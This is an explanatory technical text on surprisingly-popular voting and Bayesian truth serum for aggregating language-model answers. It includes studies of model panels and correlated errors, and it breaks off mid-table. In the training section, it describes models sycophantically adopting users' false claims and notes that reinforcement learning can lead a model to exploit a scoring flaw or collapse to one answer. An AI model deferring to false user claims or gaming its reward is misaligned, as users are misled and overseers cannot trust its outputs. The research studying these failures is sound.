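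3. Measure the error on similar questions. Collect answers and forecasts from the same panel, with the same prompts, on about 100 questions for which the average forecasts are in a similar range. Subtract the observed share from the average forecast on each question and average the differences, keeping their signs.
4. Calculate a 95% interval for that average. If its less favourable end exceeds the error in step 2, report the answer as unstable.
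5. Subtract the average error from the forecast on the original question. Then resample the respondents' answers 1,000 times. If more than 5% of the samples lead SP to a different answer, report the result as unstable for this reason too.

Step 2 concerns forecast errors in the opposite direction from those in the first table. The table starts with good forecasts and shows which error would change the answer. For Philadelphia, that error is a forecast of YES that is too low. The check starts with forecasts that may already contain an error. If SP has selected NO, the forecasts of YES may have been too high, making NO look surprisingly popular.

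Step 3 needs observed shares but no answer key. It uses signed errors because absolute errors would also count the misses that SP relies on.

An operator with paired answers and forecasts should also repeat step 3 for the respondents who gave the less common answer, since the overall average can hide their errors.

Suppose that on 100 similar questions the YES forecasts were 7 points too high on average, with a 95% interval from 4 to 10 points. The Philadelphia result passes step 4 because SP selected NO by 12 points, which is more than the upper end of the interval. With a gap of only 5 points, it would have failed. The Denver result, where SP selected YES, passes more easily because lowering the forecasts would widen its gap.

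Subtracting the 7 points from the Philadelphia forecast lowers the average to 85%, only 5 points above the observed share. If that share comes from 25 independent answers, about 23% of the samples in step 5 will select YES, so the operator should report the result as unstable. With the same share from 200 independent answers, about 3% of the samples will select YES, and the result passes.

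## How forecast errors change Bayesian truth serum scores

Bayesian truth serum (BTS) gives each respondent a numerical score, so every forecast error changes someone's score. In the surprisingly popular (SP) method, an error matters only if it changes which answer the method selects. BTS also uses logarithms, which make its scores most sensitive to errors in very small forecasts.

### The formula

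Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, builds the score from two parts:

information score = ln(observed share of the respondent's answer / geometric mean of the forecasts of that share)

prediction score = −α × (KL divergence between the observed shares and the respondent's forecast)

The geometric mean of *n* forecasts is the *n*th root of their product. The positive weight α sets how much forecasting accuracy counts. The prediction score is zero for an exact forecast and negative for any other.

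In the Philadelphia example, 80% of respondents answer YES and forecast that 95% will answer YES, while the other 20% answer NO and forecast that 80% will answer YES. The geometric mean of the forecasts is 0.95^0.8 × 0.80^0.2 = 0.918 for YES and 0.05^0.8 × 0.20^0.2 = 0.066 for NO.

| | YES respondents | NO respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share of their answer | 80% | 20% |
| Geometric mean forecast of that share | 91.8% | 6.6% |
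| Information score | −0.14 | +1.11 |
| Prediction score, α = 1 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Total | −0.28 | +1.11 |

With α = 1, the scores of the whole crowd add up to zero whatever the respondents report. Here there are four times as many YES respondents as NO respondents, and each NO respondent gains 1.11 while each YES respondent loses 0.28.

### A few low forecasts can change the sign

Suppose that 3 of 20 respondents (15%) give a certain answer. If all 20 forecast 20%, the information score for that answer is ln(0.15/0.20) = −0.29. If two of them carelessly forecast 0.1% instead, the geometric mean of the forecasts falls to 11.8% and the score rises to +0.24, turning a penalty into a reward. The arithmetic mean falls only to 18.0%, which is still above the answer's actual share and would give a score of −0.18.

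Even unbiased noise in forecasts raises the scores of rare answers more than those of common ones. Suppose 5% of respondents give an answer, and half of all respondents forecast 1% while the other half forecast 9%. The average forecast is exactly right, but the geometric mean is only 3%, so the answer scores +0.51. The common answer scores almost zero, because its forecasts of 99% and 91% have nearly the same geometric and arithmetic means. Adding respondents with the same noise doesn't reduce this effect.

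Own-answer skew can also do more damage to Bayesian truth serum than to SP, where a skew of equal strength in both camps never changes the selected answer. In the Denver example, 80% correctly answer YES and the average forecast for YES is 75%. If the YES camp forecasts 77% and the NO camp 67%, the information scores are +0.07 for YES and −0.21 for NO. If each forecast then moves halfway toward complete agreement with the respondent's own answer, the camps forecast 88.5% and 33.5%. The average is 77.5%, so SP still selects YES, but the wrong answer now has the higher information score, at +0.20 for NO and +0.09 for YES.

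The wrong answer, NO, scores higher because the large group of YES respondents now forecasts only 11.5% for NO, and low values strongly affect a geometric mean. With these forecasts, the reversal starts when the skew covers about 40% of the distance. The NO respondents' total score is still lower because their forecasts are so poor, but any YES respondent could raise their total by switching their answer to NO and keeping the same forecast.

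Compression toward 50% affects the two methods more equally. In the Philadelphia example, YES starts to score higher than NO under Bayesian truth serum at almost the same point where SP starts to select YES, when forecasts have moved about 29% of the way to 50%.

### What clipping costs

If even one respondent forecasts 0% for an answer, the geometric mean of the forecasts is zero, and the answer's information score becomes infinite if anyone gives it. The usual remedy is clipping, which raises every forecast below some minimum to that minimum. The table shows how clipping affects the score of the earlier answer with a 15% share when 19 respondents forecast 20% and one forecasts 0%.

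| Minimum forecast | Geometric mean | Information score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.2% | −0.14 |
| 0.1% | 15.3% | −0.02 |
| 0.01% | 13.7% | +0.09 |
| One in a trillion | 5.4% | +1.01 |

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) uses a small coefficient to avoid logarithms of zero, and notes that the distortion to incentives can be made as small as desired by shrinking the coefficient. This suits ideal respondents, who forecast 0% only when they are certain. But with language models that write round numbers, a tiny minimum gives enormous weight to a 0% that is only the result of rounding.

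A larger minimum has drawbacks too. If respondents forecast that 0.2% of them will give an answer and 0.5% do, the answer should score ln(0.5/0.2) = +0.92. A minimum of 1% raises the forecast to 1%, so the answer scores ln(0.5/1) = −0.69. Respondents also lose any reason to distinguish between forecasts of 0.2% and 1%.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, ask for forecasts in whole percentages and set the minimum forecast at one in a trillion. Suppose that in one of their groups of 64 responses, 63 answer TRUE and one answers FALSE, while half of the group forecasts 99% TRUE and the other half 100%. These forecasts are excellent, but the lone FALSE gets an information score of about 12. With a minimum of 1/64, or 1.6%, it would get zero.

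Setting the minimum to one respondent's share is a sensible default for small groups. It prevents a single mistaken answer from earning a positive information score, but it also prevents a lone respondent who really knows something from earning one.

### An under-forecast answer pays everyone who gives it

Everyone who gives the same answer receives the same information score. If the crowd always underestimates how many people will choose an option, anyone who chooses it therefore receives a positive information score, whether or not they believe it.

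For example, if respondents who answer YES to the Philadelphia question forecast 75% instead of 95%, with everything else unchanged, YES would earn +0.05 and NO would earn −0.18. A respondent who knows that the capital is Harrisburg would then gain 0.23 by answering YES instead of NO. In a large crowd, this switch would not lower their prediction score, which depends on their forecast and everyone's answers.

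Survey respondents would have to notice the error to exploit it, and most probably wouldn't. Training can lead a language model to exploit the error without noticing it, because training makes answers that earn a higher reward more likely.

### BTS as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used BTS to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's stated view. They trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes responses with positive results more likely. The group of 64 responses serves as the BTS crowd, so the reward needs no answer key.

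They drafted 1,000 true/false questions with ChatGPT, checked them, and used 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Each question came with a statement from a user, which was often false. For example, one question is whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. It is, but the user claims to come from Erdenet and says that Erdenet is the capital. Each response contains an answer and a forecast of the percentage who will say "true".

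In the prompt, the forecast is about "people on Earth", but the reward compares it with the other responses in the group. Mytsyk and colleagues use the human percentage as a stand-in for the group's percentage and list this untested assumption as a limitation. The two percentages can be far apart. On the Mongolia question, every response in one training group gave in to the user and answered "false". The paper includes three of these responses, with forecasts that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would say "true". These forecasts may be reasonable for people, but they are far from the group's actual 0%.

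If all 64 forecasts had the same mix of values but four responses had correctly answered "true", BTS would have strongly favored the sycophantic answer, "false", scoring it about +2.2 and "true" about −2.5. When the group is unanimous, as it was here, all responses get the same information score, so only differences in forecasting accuracy affect the update.

#### The effect of a respondent's own answer

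The group's observed shares include the response being scored, so the forecast that maximises a response's prediction score is slightly closer to its own answer than an honest forecast of the others' answers would be. In a group of 64, if 95% of the other responses are expected to be YES, the best forecast is 95.1% for a response that answers YES and 93.5% for one that answers NO. In a panel of five, the figures would be 96% and 76%.

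Mytsyk and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears when α = 1. A respondent's own forecast also enters the geometric mean used for their information score, and at this weight that effect exactly cancels the incentive. The respondent's best forecast is the share they expect among the others, for any group size and whichever answer they give. No other weight has this property. An operator who pays respondents by their BTS scores with α = 1 should therefore ask them to forecast the others' answers, especially in a small panel.

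#### What the theorems cover

Two further theorems concern the answers. Under the first, a sycophantic response in a very large group scores lower on average than an honest one, even if some of the other responses are sycophantic. Under the second, a group can't raise its average information score by agreeing in advance on a common rule for answering. The group can match the honest score if everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, but a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up doing this.

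The result on sycophancy assumes that the forecasts already account for sycophancy in the group. Suppose 30% of honest responses would agree with the user, but half of all responses agree with the user regardless. The user's answer then makes up 0.5 + 0.5 × 30% = 65% of responses. If the forecasts for that answer are still 30%, it scores ln(0.65/0.30) = +0.77 and the other answer scores −0.69, so sycophancy is rewarded until the forecasts account for it.

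The result is also an average over questions. Mytsyk and colleagues describe a case in which everyone forecasts about 50% and, on one question, 90% of honest responses agree with the user. Following the user then scores 0.59, while honest responses average 0.37. When only 10% agree, following the user scores −1.61 and honest responses still average 0.37. If the two kinds of question are equally common, following the user averages −0.51, well below the honest average. With these numbers, following the user would score higher on average only if more than 90% of questions were of the first kind.

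The theorems compare expected rewards, so they don't prove that training will make a model less sycophantic. GRPO's updates also depend on noise, the model's starting point and which responses it samples.

#### Results

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The user's statement changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the statement present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell from 97% to 95%. These figures come from an ordinary prompt that didn't ask for a forecast.

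Mytsyk and colleagues then trained the same model with different rewards. The table shows the changes in percentage points under the ordinary prompt.

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's statement | Accuracy with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Information and prediction scores, equal weights | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Double weight on prediction | −21.0 | +16 |
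| Double weight on information | −14.0 | +12 |
| Correctness, using the answer key | −18.0 | +17 |

Training on the information score alone failed badly. When the prompt also asked for a forecast, the model gave the same answer to every question. Responses with the same answer get the same score under this reward even if their forecasts differ, so the reward doesn't directly train the model to match its forecasts to the observed shares. This failure is the study's best evidence that BTS training needs something to keep the forecasts accurate.

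The result for the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't directly reward any answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt itself may matter, since it includes a promise to reward answers that are more common than expected, though they didn't test this. So we can't attribute all of the improvement from full BTS to its reward for surprisingly common answers.

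They also didn't compare the forecasts with the groups' observed shares, so it's unclear how accurate the forecasts became. Their theory predicts that sycophancy will rise at first, while the forecasts are still inaccurate. Sycophancy did rise at first in four of the five runs with BTS rewards, but they ran each configuration only once, so this may be noise.

The benefit was less consistent in four other models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On the same true/false questions under the ordinary prompt, training shifted the share of answers changed by the user's statement by between −9.2 and +3.0 points, and none of the shifts was statistically significant. In a separate test with five rounds of user pressure, all five models held their position longer after training, three of them significantly longer.

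BTS also took about 80 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning on examples with correct answers, which reduced the share of changed answers to 1%. Lehmann likewise advises comparing reports directly with the truth whenever it is available. BTS makes more sense as a reward when there is no answer key, but then the operator can't detect a collapse like the one above by measuring accuracy. The operator can instead check whether the model has started giving the same answer to nearly every question.

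### Robust BTS for small groups

BTS guarantees an incentive for honesty only in a large enough group, and the required size depends on the respondents' prior, which the operator doesn't know. In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, Witkowski and Parkes (2012) present a version for two-option questions that works with any group of at least three respondents who share a prior.

To score a respondent, robust BTS picks two others, a reference and a peer. It takes the reference's forecast of the YES share and raises it by an amount δ if the respondent answered YES, or lowers it by δ if they answered NO. It then scores this shifted forecast against the peer's answer, using a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. The respondent's own forecast earns a second score against the same peer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the payment as

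S(reference's forecast ± δ, peer's answer) + S(own forecast, peer's answer),

where S(*p*, YES) = 2*p* − *p*² and S(*p*, NO) = −*p*².

Suppose the reference forecasts *p* and the peer answers YES with probability *q*. The expected payment for answering YES minus that for answering NO is

[2*q*(*p* + δ) − (*p* + δ)²] − [2*q*(*p* − δ) − (*p* − δ)²] = 4δ(*q* − *p*).

Answering YES therefore scores higher exactly when the peer is more likely to say YES than the reference predicted. If δ is the same for every reference, averaging over references compares the observed share with the arithmetic mean of the forecasts, as SP does. Mytsyk and colleagues set δ to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which keeps the shifted forecast between 0% and 100%. A reference who forecasts exactly 0% or 100% then has no effect on which answer scores higher, so forecasts don't need clipping.

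This version is robust to small groups and extreme forecasts, but not to biased forecasts. If the people who answer YES to the Philadelphia question forecast 75%, robust BTS also gives YES a higher score than NO.

A single response's score is also noisy. With the original Philadelphia forecasts and Mytsyk and colleagues' δ, answering NO earns only 0.024 more than answering YES on average. When the reference forecasts 95%, the first part of a NO respondent's score is 1.8 points higher if the peer answered YES than if the peer answered NO. Chance therefore affects a single score far more than the respondent's choice of answer does. An operator could reduce this noise by averaging over many references and peers.

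This noise may explain why robust BTS did poorly as a training reward. In Mytsyk and colleagues' experiment, training with it increased the share of answers changed by the user's statement by 11.3 points under the ordinary prompt. A randomised version that kept the group's total reward fixed increased the share by only 0.2 points. Neither version significantly reduced the share, even though robust BTS has the stronger guarantee for a group of 64.

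They also tried a reward from *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) that doesn't use forecasts. The reward is positive when a response matches a randomly chosen peer, and larger when the shared answer has been rare. They used the next response in the group as the peer and measured rarity from the model's own earlier answers to the same question. If 90% of those answers were YES and 10% were NO, matching NO answers would score 0.90 each, matching YES answers would score 0.01 each, and a mismatch would score -0.10.

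This reward reduced the share of changed answers by 15.0 points, compared with 19.0 for BTS, so a model can become less sycophantic without making any forecasts. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more reduces sycophancy, since BTS and Peer Truth Serum both do this and the two robust versions don't. They acknowledge that noise in the robust scores is an equally plausible explanation.

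*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends robust BTS to questions with more than two options while keeping its guarantee for small groups.

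## What happened when panels of language models were polled

Two studies from 2026 used forecasts to choose among language models' answers, then checked the choices against known answers. One tested the "surprisingly popular" method (SP) on yes/no questions, and the other tested SP and several versions of Bayesian truth serum (BTS) on code reviews. The forecasts did not make a panel reliably more accurate in either study.

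### Five open models and 335 questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues polled Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The questions came from four sets:

- 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge
- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 everyday scenarios from Com2Sense, which the models had to judge as sensible or not
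- 100 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs, a new set called Predict-the-Future

Each model answered every question 25 times and forecast the split in 25 separate runs. The table treats each model's 25 runs as a separate crowd and averages the results over the models. Com2Sense has results for only four models.

| Question set | Average single answer correct | Majority vote correct | SP correct | SP minus majority, range over models |
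|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 19.7% | 18.9% | 19.3% | −2.3 to +5.2 points |
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 73.6% | 74.0% | −1.1 to +2.2 points |
| Com2Sense | 63.7% | 46.4% | 49.7% | −1.8 to +6.1 points |
| Predict-the-Future | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.5% | −1.7 to +5.0 points |

On three of the sets, SP's average lead over majority vote is less than half a point. The two rules probably chose the same answer most of the time, because each model's runs varied little. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases, and SP has no basis for overturning a unanimous vote.

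The larger gain on Com2Sense is suspect. GPT-oss-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of the questions. For both figures to be correct, an average of at least 39% of its runs must have been right on the questions where the majority was wrong. Votes that close should often flip when repeated, but changing the temperature changed the most common answer in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases. GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3-32B show the same mismatch, and SP gained only on these three models. An error in reading or counting the replies could explain both the mismatch and the gain.

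Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled the five models' votes. They compared majority vote and SP with taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by stated confidence, and weighting votes by forecast popularity. No single rule did best on all four sets.

### Inverting SP on Humanity's Last Exam

As a diagnostic, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also selected the opposite of whatever SP selected. On HLE, this was right 80% of the time. They conclude that the surprise gap tended to favor wrong answers on HLE, and that a signal can't verify answers if its direction changes from one question set to another.

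With two options, the inverse rule is right exactly when SP is wrong, so SP got about 7 of the 35 questions right. Coin tosses would do that badly only about 3 times in 10,000, so bad luck isn't a good explanation. A better explanation is that HLE's makers tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. A panel that shares those models' mistakes will be wrong on most of the remaining questions, so the inverse of almost any rule will look accurate.

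The paper also reports 5.7% accuracy on HLE (2 of 35 questions) without identifying the rule that produced it. If that figure is for the pooled majority vote, inverting the majority would have been right on 33 of the 35 questions (94%), which is better than inverting SP.

This reading may also resolve a contradiction in the paper. The main text describes HLE as SP's worst failure, but the appendix reports "large gains" for SP there. If the majority got 2 questions right and SP got 7, SP was usually wrong but still improved on the majority.

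Five more correct answers would be weak evidence for SP, however, because when the majority is wrong on 33 of 35 questions, almost any departure from it helps. A rule that ignored the forecasts and reversed the majority on six random questions would also get about 7 right.

The BoolQ results suggest a problem with the pooled forecasts. The main text reports that the inverse rule performed at or near chance on the sets other than HLE. On BoolQ, SP was therefore right only about half the time with the pooled votes, compared with 60 to 82% of the time within single models. The appendix also reports that SP lowered accuracy on BoolQ. It seems that SP often chose the minority answer in the pool, which would help on HLE and hurt on BoolQ. Exaggerated forecasts would cause this, and forecasts about the wrong population might too.

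The ranking of the models is another sign of selection. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest, was right by majority vote on about 10 of the 35 HLE questions, and GPT-oss-120B on about 3. The order reversed on BoolQ, where Gemma scored 61% and GPT-oss-120B scored 80%. A weaker model may be less likely to give the particular wrong answers that stronger models gave. If so, the minority that was right on HLE was no better informed than the majority, whereas SP relies on a better-informed minority.

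### How good the forecasts were

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that models' forecasts of vote shares correlated strongly with the actual shares, but their stated confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. They conclude that models are better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying what is true.

Forecasts can correlate strongly with the panel's answers and still be unsuitable for SP. Suppose the panel's YES shares on three questions are 60%, 80% and 100%, and the average forecasts of those shares are 55%, 65% and 75%. The correlation is perfect, but YES is surprisingly popular on all three questions, whatever the correct answers are. A plot in the study also shows that each model's average forecast is close to the average agreement, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such averages.

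The two correlations are also not directly comparable. A perfect forecast of vote shares has a correlation of 1 with them, but even perfectly calibrated confidence can have a much lower correlation with being right, because each answer is either right or wrong. For example, if a model states 60% confidence on half of the questions and 90% on the other half, and is right exactly that often, the correlation is only 0.35. The study's calibration plots are better evidence against the models' confidence, because they show confidence rising faster than accuracy.

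Three features of the design make it hard to say how far the forecasts were to blame:

- The same forecast prompt, about "language models", served for the single-model crowds and for the pool.
- Missing forecasts counted as 50%, and the study doesn't report how many there were. The resulting pull toward majority vote could have hidden a gain on HLE or prevented a loss on BoolQ.
- Because answers and forecasts came from separate runs, the study couldn't check whether the runs that answered correctly expected others to be wrong. At most, it could compare one model with another.

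*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the main conclusion that polling more models doesn't establish the truth.

### Four models reviewing code

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu (2026) had four language models judge 871 code-review items. Liu used Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) to choose the panel's answer, not to reward or train the models. All the BTS variants and the "surprisingly popular" method (SP) were about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote. A smaller trial with 150 questions from three general tests (MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC Challenge) showed the same pattern.

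One percentage point is about nine of the 871 items, and the reported significance levels allow a closer estimate. Liu used McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one rule got right and the other got wrong. If there are *n* such items and the same rule is wrong on all of them, the exact two-sided test gives *p* = 2 × 0.5^*n*.

| Items, all lost by the rule | *p* from the formula | Rule for which Liu reports this *p* |
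|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.031 | BTS, variant E |
| 8 | 0.0078 | BTS, variant I, and SP |
| 9 | 0.0039 | BTS, variant C |

The close match suggests that each rule changed whether the panel was right on only 6 to 9 of the 871 items, always for the worse. SP would have turned eight correct answers into wrong ones and corrected none. The losses would be 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points, which fits Liu's "about one point".

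The panel's small size may have contributed. If the items had two possible verdicts, four models could split only 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2. In a 3–1 split the majority has 75% of the votes, so SP selects the lone dissenter's answer whenever the forecasts for the majority's answer average more than 75%. On an easy item, where 80% would be a sensible forecast, one model's mistake would be enough to make SP select the wrong answer.

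The forecasts looked more useful for calibration. Every BTS variant had an expected calibration error 21 to 32% lower than that of majority vote. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

A rule can reduce calibration error without knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 100 items and right on 92 of them. If the vote share is used as the confidence, the confidence is 100%, which is 8 points too high. Lowering it to 94% on every item cuts the error to 2 points and leaves accuracy unchanged. Liu explains both results by saying that BTS shrinks the panel's most extreme verdicts, which reduces overconfidence but loses some accuracy.

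An operator who wants BTS only for calibration should therefore compare it with a simpler method that shrinks every vote share toward equal shares by a fixed proportion, chosen on items with known answers. If the simpler method is just as well calibrated, the forecasts have not improved calibration.

Liu also tested conformal prediction, which reports a set of possible answers. The method uses items with known answers to adjust the sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. SP came closest to the chosen rates, missing them by an average of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the full BTS score.

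Liu blames the loss of accuracy on three violated assumptions. The models share much of their training data, they aren't strategic agents, and their stated confidences are random samples of text instead of coherent beliefs. The lack of strategy can't explain SP's losses, because SP offers no reward to respond to. Noise in the stated confidences matters more in a panel of four than in a large one. Shared training data is the most serious of the three problems, because adding similar models wouldn't fix it.

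### How alike models answer

Models can predict each other well even on questions that have no right answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word replies. The first versions of the census covered 44 models, and the October 2026 version covers 105. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

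People's answers vary much more than models' answers. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had data on the first answers that American students gave around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named oak first. The gap is large, though the procedures differed because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

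Parikh didn't ask for forecasts. Still, a model that answers "oak" and expects nearly every other model to do the same would be right, although oak is no more correct than elm. It needs no insight into other models, because it can use its own answer as the forecast. This method can fail badly when a model predicts people's answers. When asked to name a country, 66% of the students said the United States, while the models gave that answer twice in 820 replies.

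Models that avoid the most common answer are also predictable. When models didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time. Reasoning doesn't add variety either. Of the 25 models in which Parikh could switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

Models also share errors on questions with right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got an item wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the items, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

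At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the items. Fifteen independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so this result doesn't show that an informed minority existed on almost every question. The models don't guess independently, and some of the lone correct answers probably reflect real knowledge, but counting correct answers can't separate these from lucky guesses.

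A model repeats the same wrong answer more on some problem sets than on others. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied mathematics problems where a model's most frequent answer was wrong, using 200 runs per problem. On the MATH set, the most common wrong answer accounted for 65 to 87% of wrong answers, depending on the model. On AIME, a set of competition problems, it accounted for 20 to 63%.

The models also received random strings of 32 characters, with instructions to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain agreement about random strings, so the models must also have response tendencies in common.

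Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Across 1,000 items, the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

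*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

With a correlation of 0.391 between models, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent models. Using models from different developers helps little, since pairs from the same developer were only slightly more alike than other pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so choosing more accurate models might not make a panel more independent.

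Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Weighting the votes with methods that learn from past answers closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors on any of four datasets.

Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the annotators'. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

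The nine models were still right more often when they were unanimous (91% of the time) than when they disagreed (63%). *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests using agreement as a sign that a question needs extra checking, but in Kohli's data, an operator would have found more errors by checking the items on which the models disagreed.

Other models can be more informative than more runs of the same model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested how well agreement predicts whether a model's answer is right. For four of five small models, agreement with two large models from other families was a better predictor than agreement among 100 of the model's own runs. For Mistral-7B, a correct answer had a higher agreement score than a wrong one 82% of the time when agreement was measured with the two large models, and 70% of the time when it was measured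 among its own runs. Much of the benefit may come from the size of the other models, since a typical pair of models helped less and gave no significant improvement for Qwen2.5-7B.

Correlated errors are harder to interpret when the questions are about the future. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), six models forecast the outcomes of prediction-market questions. The average correlation between their squared errors was 0.42 for events before their knowledge cutoff and 0.62 for later ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But two forecasters who give every event a 30% chance have perfectly correlated errors, even if 30% is the best possible forecast. High correlations on future events may therefore arise more because none of the models knows the outcomes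 than because they make the same mistakes.

### Three explanations for SP's failure

SP can fail because the forecasts are poor, because they are too close to the actual vote shares, or because no informed minority exists. Two questions like the Philadelphia one, with invented numbers, illustrate how these causes differ. YES is correct on the first question and NO on the second.

| Explanation | YES share when YES is correct | YES share when NO is correct | Average forecasts of YES | Surprise gaps for YES |
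|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor forecasts | 100% | 80% | 76%, 76% | +24, +4 |
| Forecasts too close to the actual shares | 100% | 80% | 100%, 80% | 0, 0 |
| No informed minority | 80% | 80% | 80%, 80% | 0, 0 |

In the first two cases, the votes contain the information SP needs. In the first, however, the forecasts are so low that SP selects YES both times, and in the second, the forecasters already know how each vote will turn out. In the third case, the NO answers are slips that occur equally often whether or not YES is correct, and the forecasts are already as good as they can be.

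The surprise gaps alone can't tell the second case from the third. An operator first needs to check, on questions with known answers, whether the YES share is higher when YES is correct. The gaps help decide between the first two cases only if it is.

On BoolQ, the votes were clearly informative, because the majority answers of four of the five models were right on 70 to 80% of the questions. If pooled SP really fell to about 50%, the lack of an informed minority can't be the main reason. Either the forecasts were poor for this pool, or they were so close to the actual shares that noise determined the sign of the gap between them. The strong correlation between forecasts and shares fits both explanations.

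Every rule performed near chance on Predict-the-Future, which suggests that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. However, votes can contain information even when the majority vote is at chance. For example, if 45% of answers are YES when an event will happen and 30% are YES when it won't, the majority answer is always NO, but a threshold of 37% would sort the questions perfectly. Ruling this out requires trying other thresholds, and 100 questions are too few to exclude a weak signal.

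HLE can't settle this because of how its questions were selected. The smallest model's better result hints that the correct minority wasn't better informed, but the difference was only about seven questions.

Liu's results don't separate poor forecasts from noise. If SP reversed the majority more or less at random on close items, and the majority was right on 80% of those, SP would be wrong on all eight reversals about 17% of the time. SP apparently corrected no errors, which suggests that informed dissenters were rare on this panel or that the forecasts didn't reveal them.

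Anyone with the votes and answer key from either study could run a more direct test. For each question, they would replace the models' average forecast with the average YES share on similar questions, which estimates the implied prior, and apply SP again. If SP then beat majority vote, the models' forecasts were the problem. If it did not, the votes probably contained too little information for better forecasts to help.

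## Correcting skewed forecasts

An operator can correct forecasts that are consistently wrong in the same way, such as always being too high for the most common answer. The methods range from ones that need no polling to ones that need answers to thousands of questions. These corrections help SP only if poor forecasts are causing it to fail.

### Repairs without any polling

The easiest fix is to describe the reference population more clearly, as in the example prompt pair. Naming a demographic group in a prompt that is already clear helps much less. Kambhatla and colleagues found that stated forecasts for particular groups averaged 80.1 when the prompt didn't mention the group and 81.1 when it did, on the scale where 100 means identical shares.

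Fuller descriptions helped more in the October 2026 audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė. They gave each model the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, one at a time, and averaged the forecasts. For 12 of 13 models, this average was closer to the real answer shares than a forecast made without a profile. One model's Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.154 to 0.078, though several others barely improved.

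Averaging forecasts from several wordings of the prompt cancels only the errors that change with the wording. Kambhatla and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They collected five single answers per question, either by repeating one prompt or by paraphrasing it. Repeating scored 64.0 with or without a group in the prompt, while paraphrasing scored 64.1 without a group and 66.4 with one. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tried more than a dozen instructions for answering as someone from a given country, and the choice of instruction had only a modest effect on the error.

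The errors that models share limit how much averaging their forecasts can help. Zerhoudi's six models had 58% of their error variance in common, so averaging all six reduces the typical error of a single model by about 19%, and adding more models with the same overlap could not bring the reduction above 24%.

### Mixing with base rates

With a small pilot, the operator can mix each forecast with base rates, which are the average answer shares on similar questions:

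corrected forecast = *w* × model's forecast + (1 − *w*) × base rate.

The table does this for the earlier four-option example, with equal weights.

| Option | Model's forecast | Base rate | Equal mix | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 8% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
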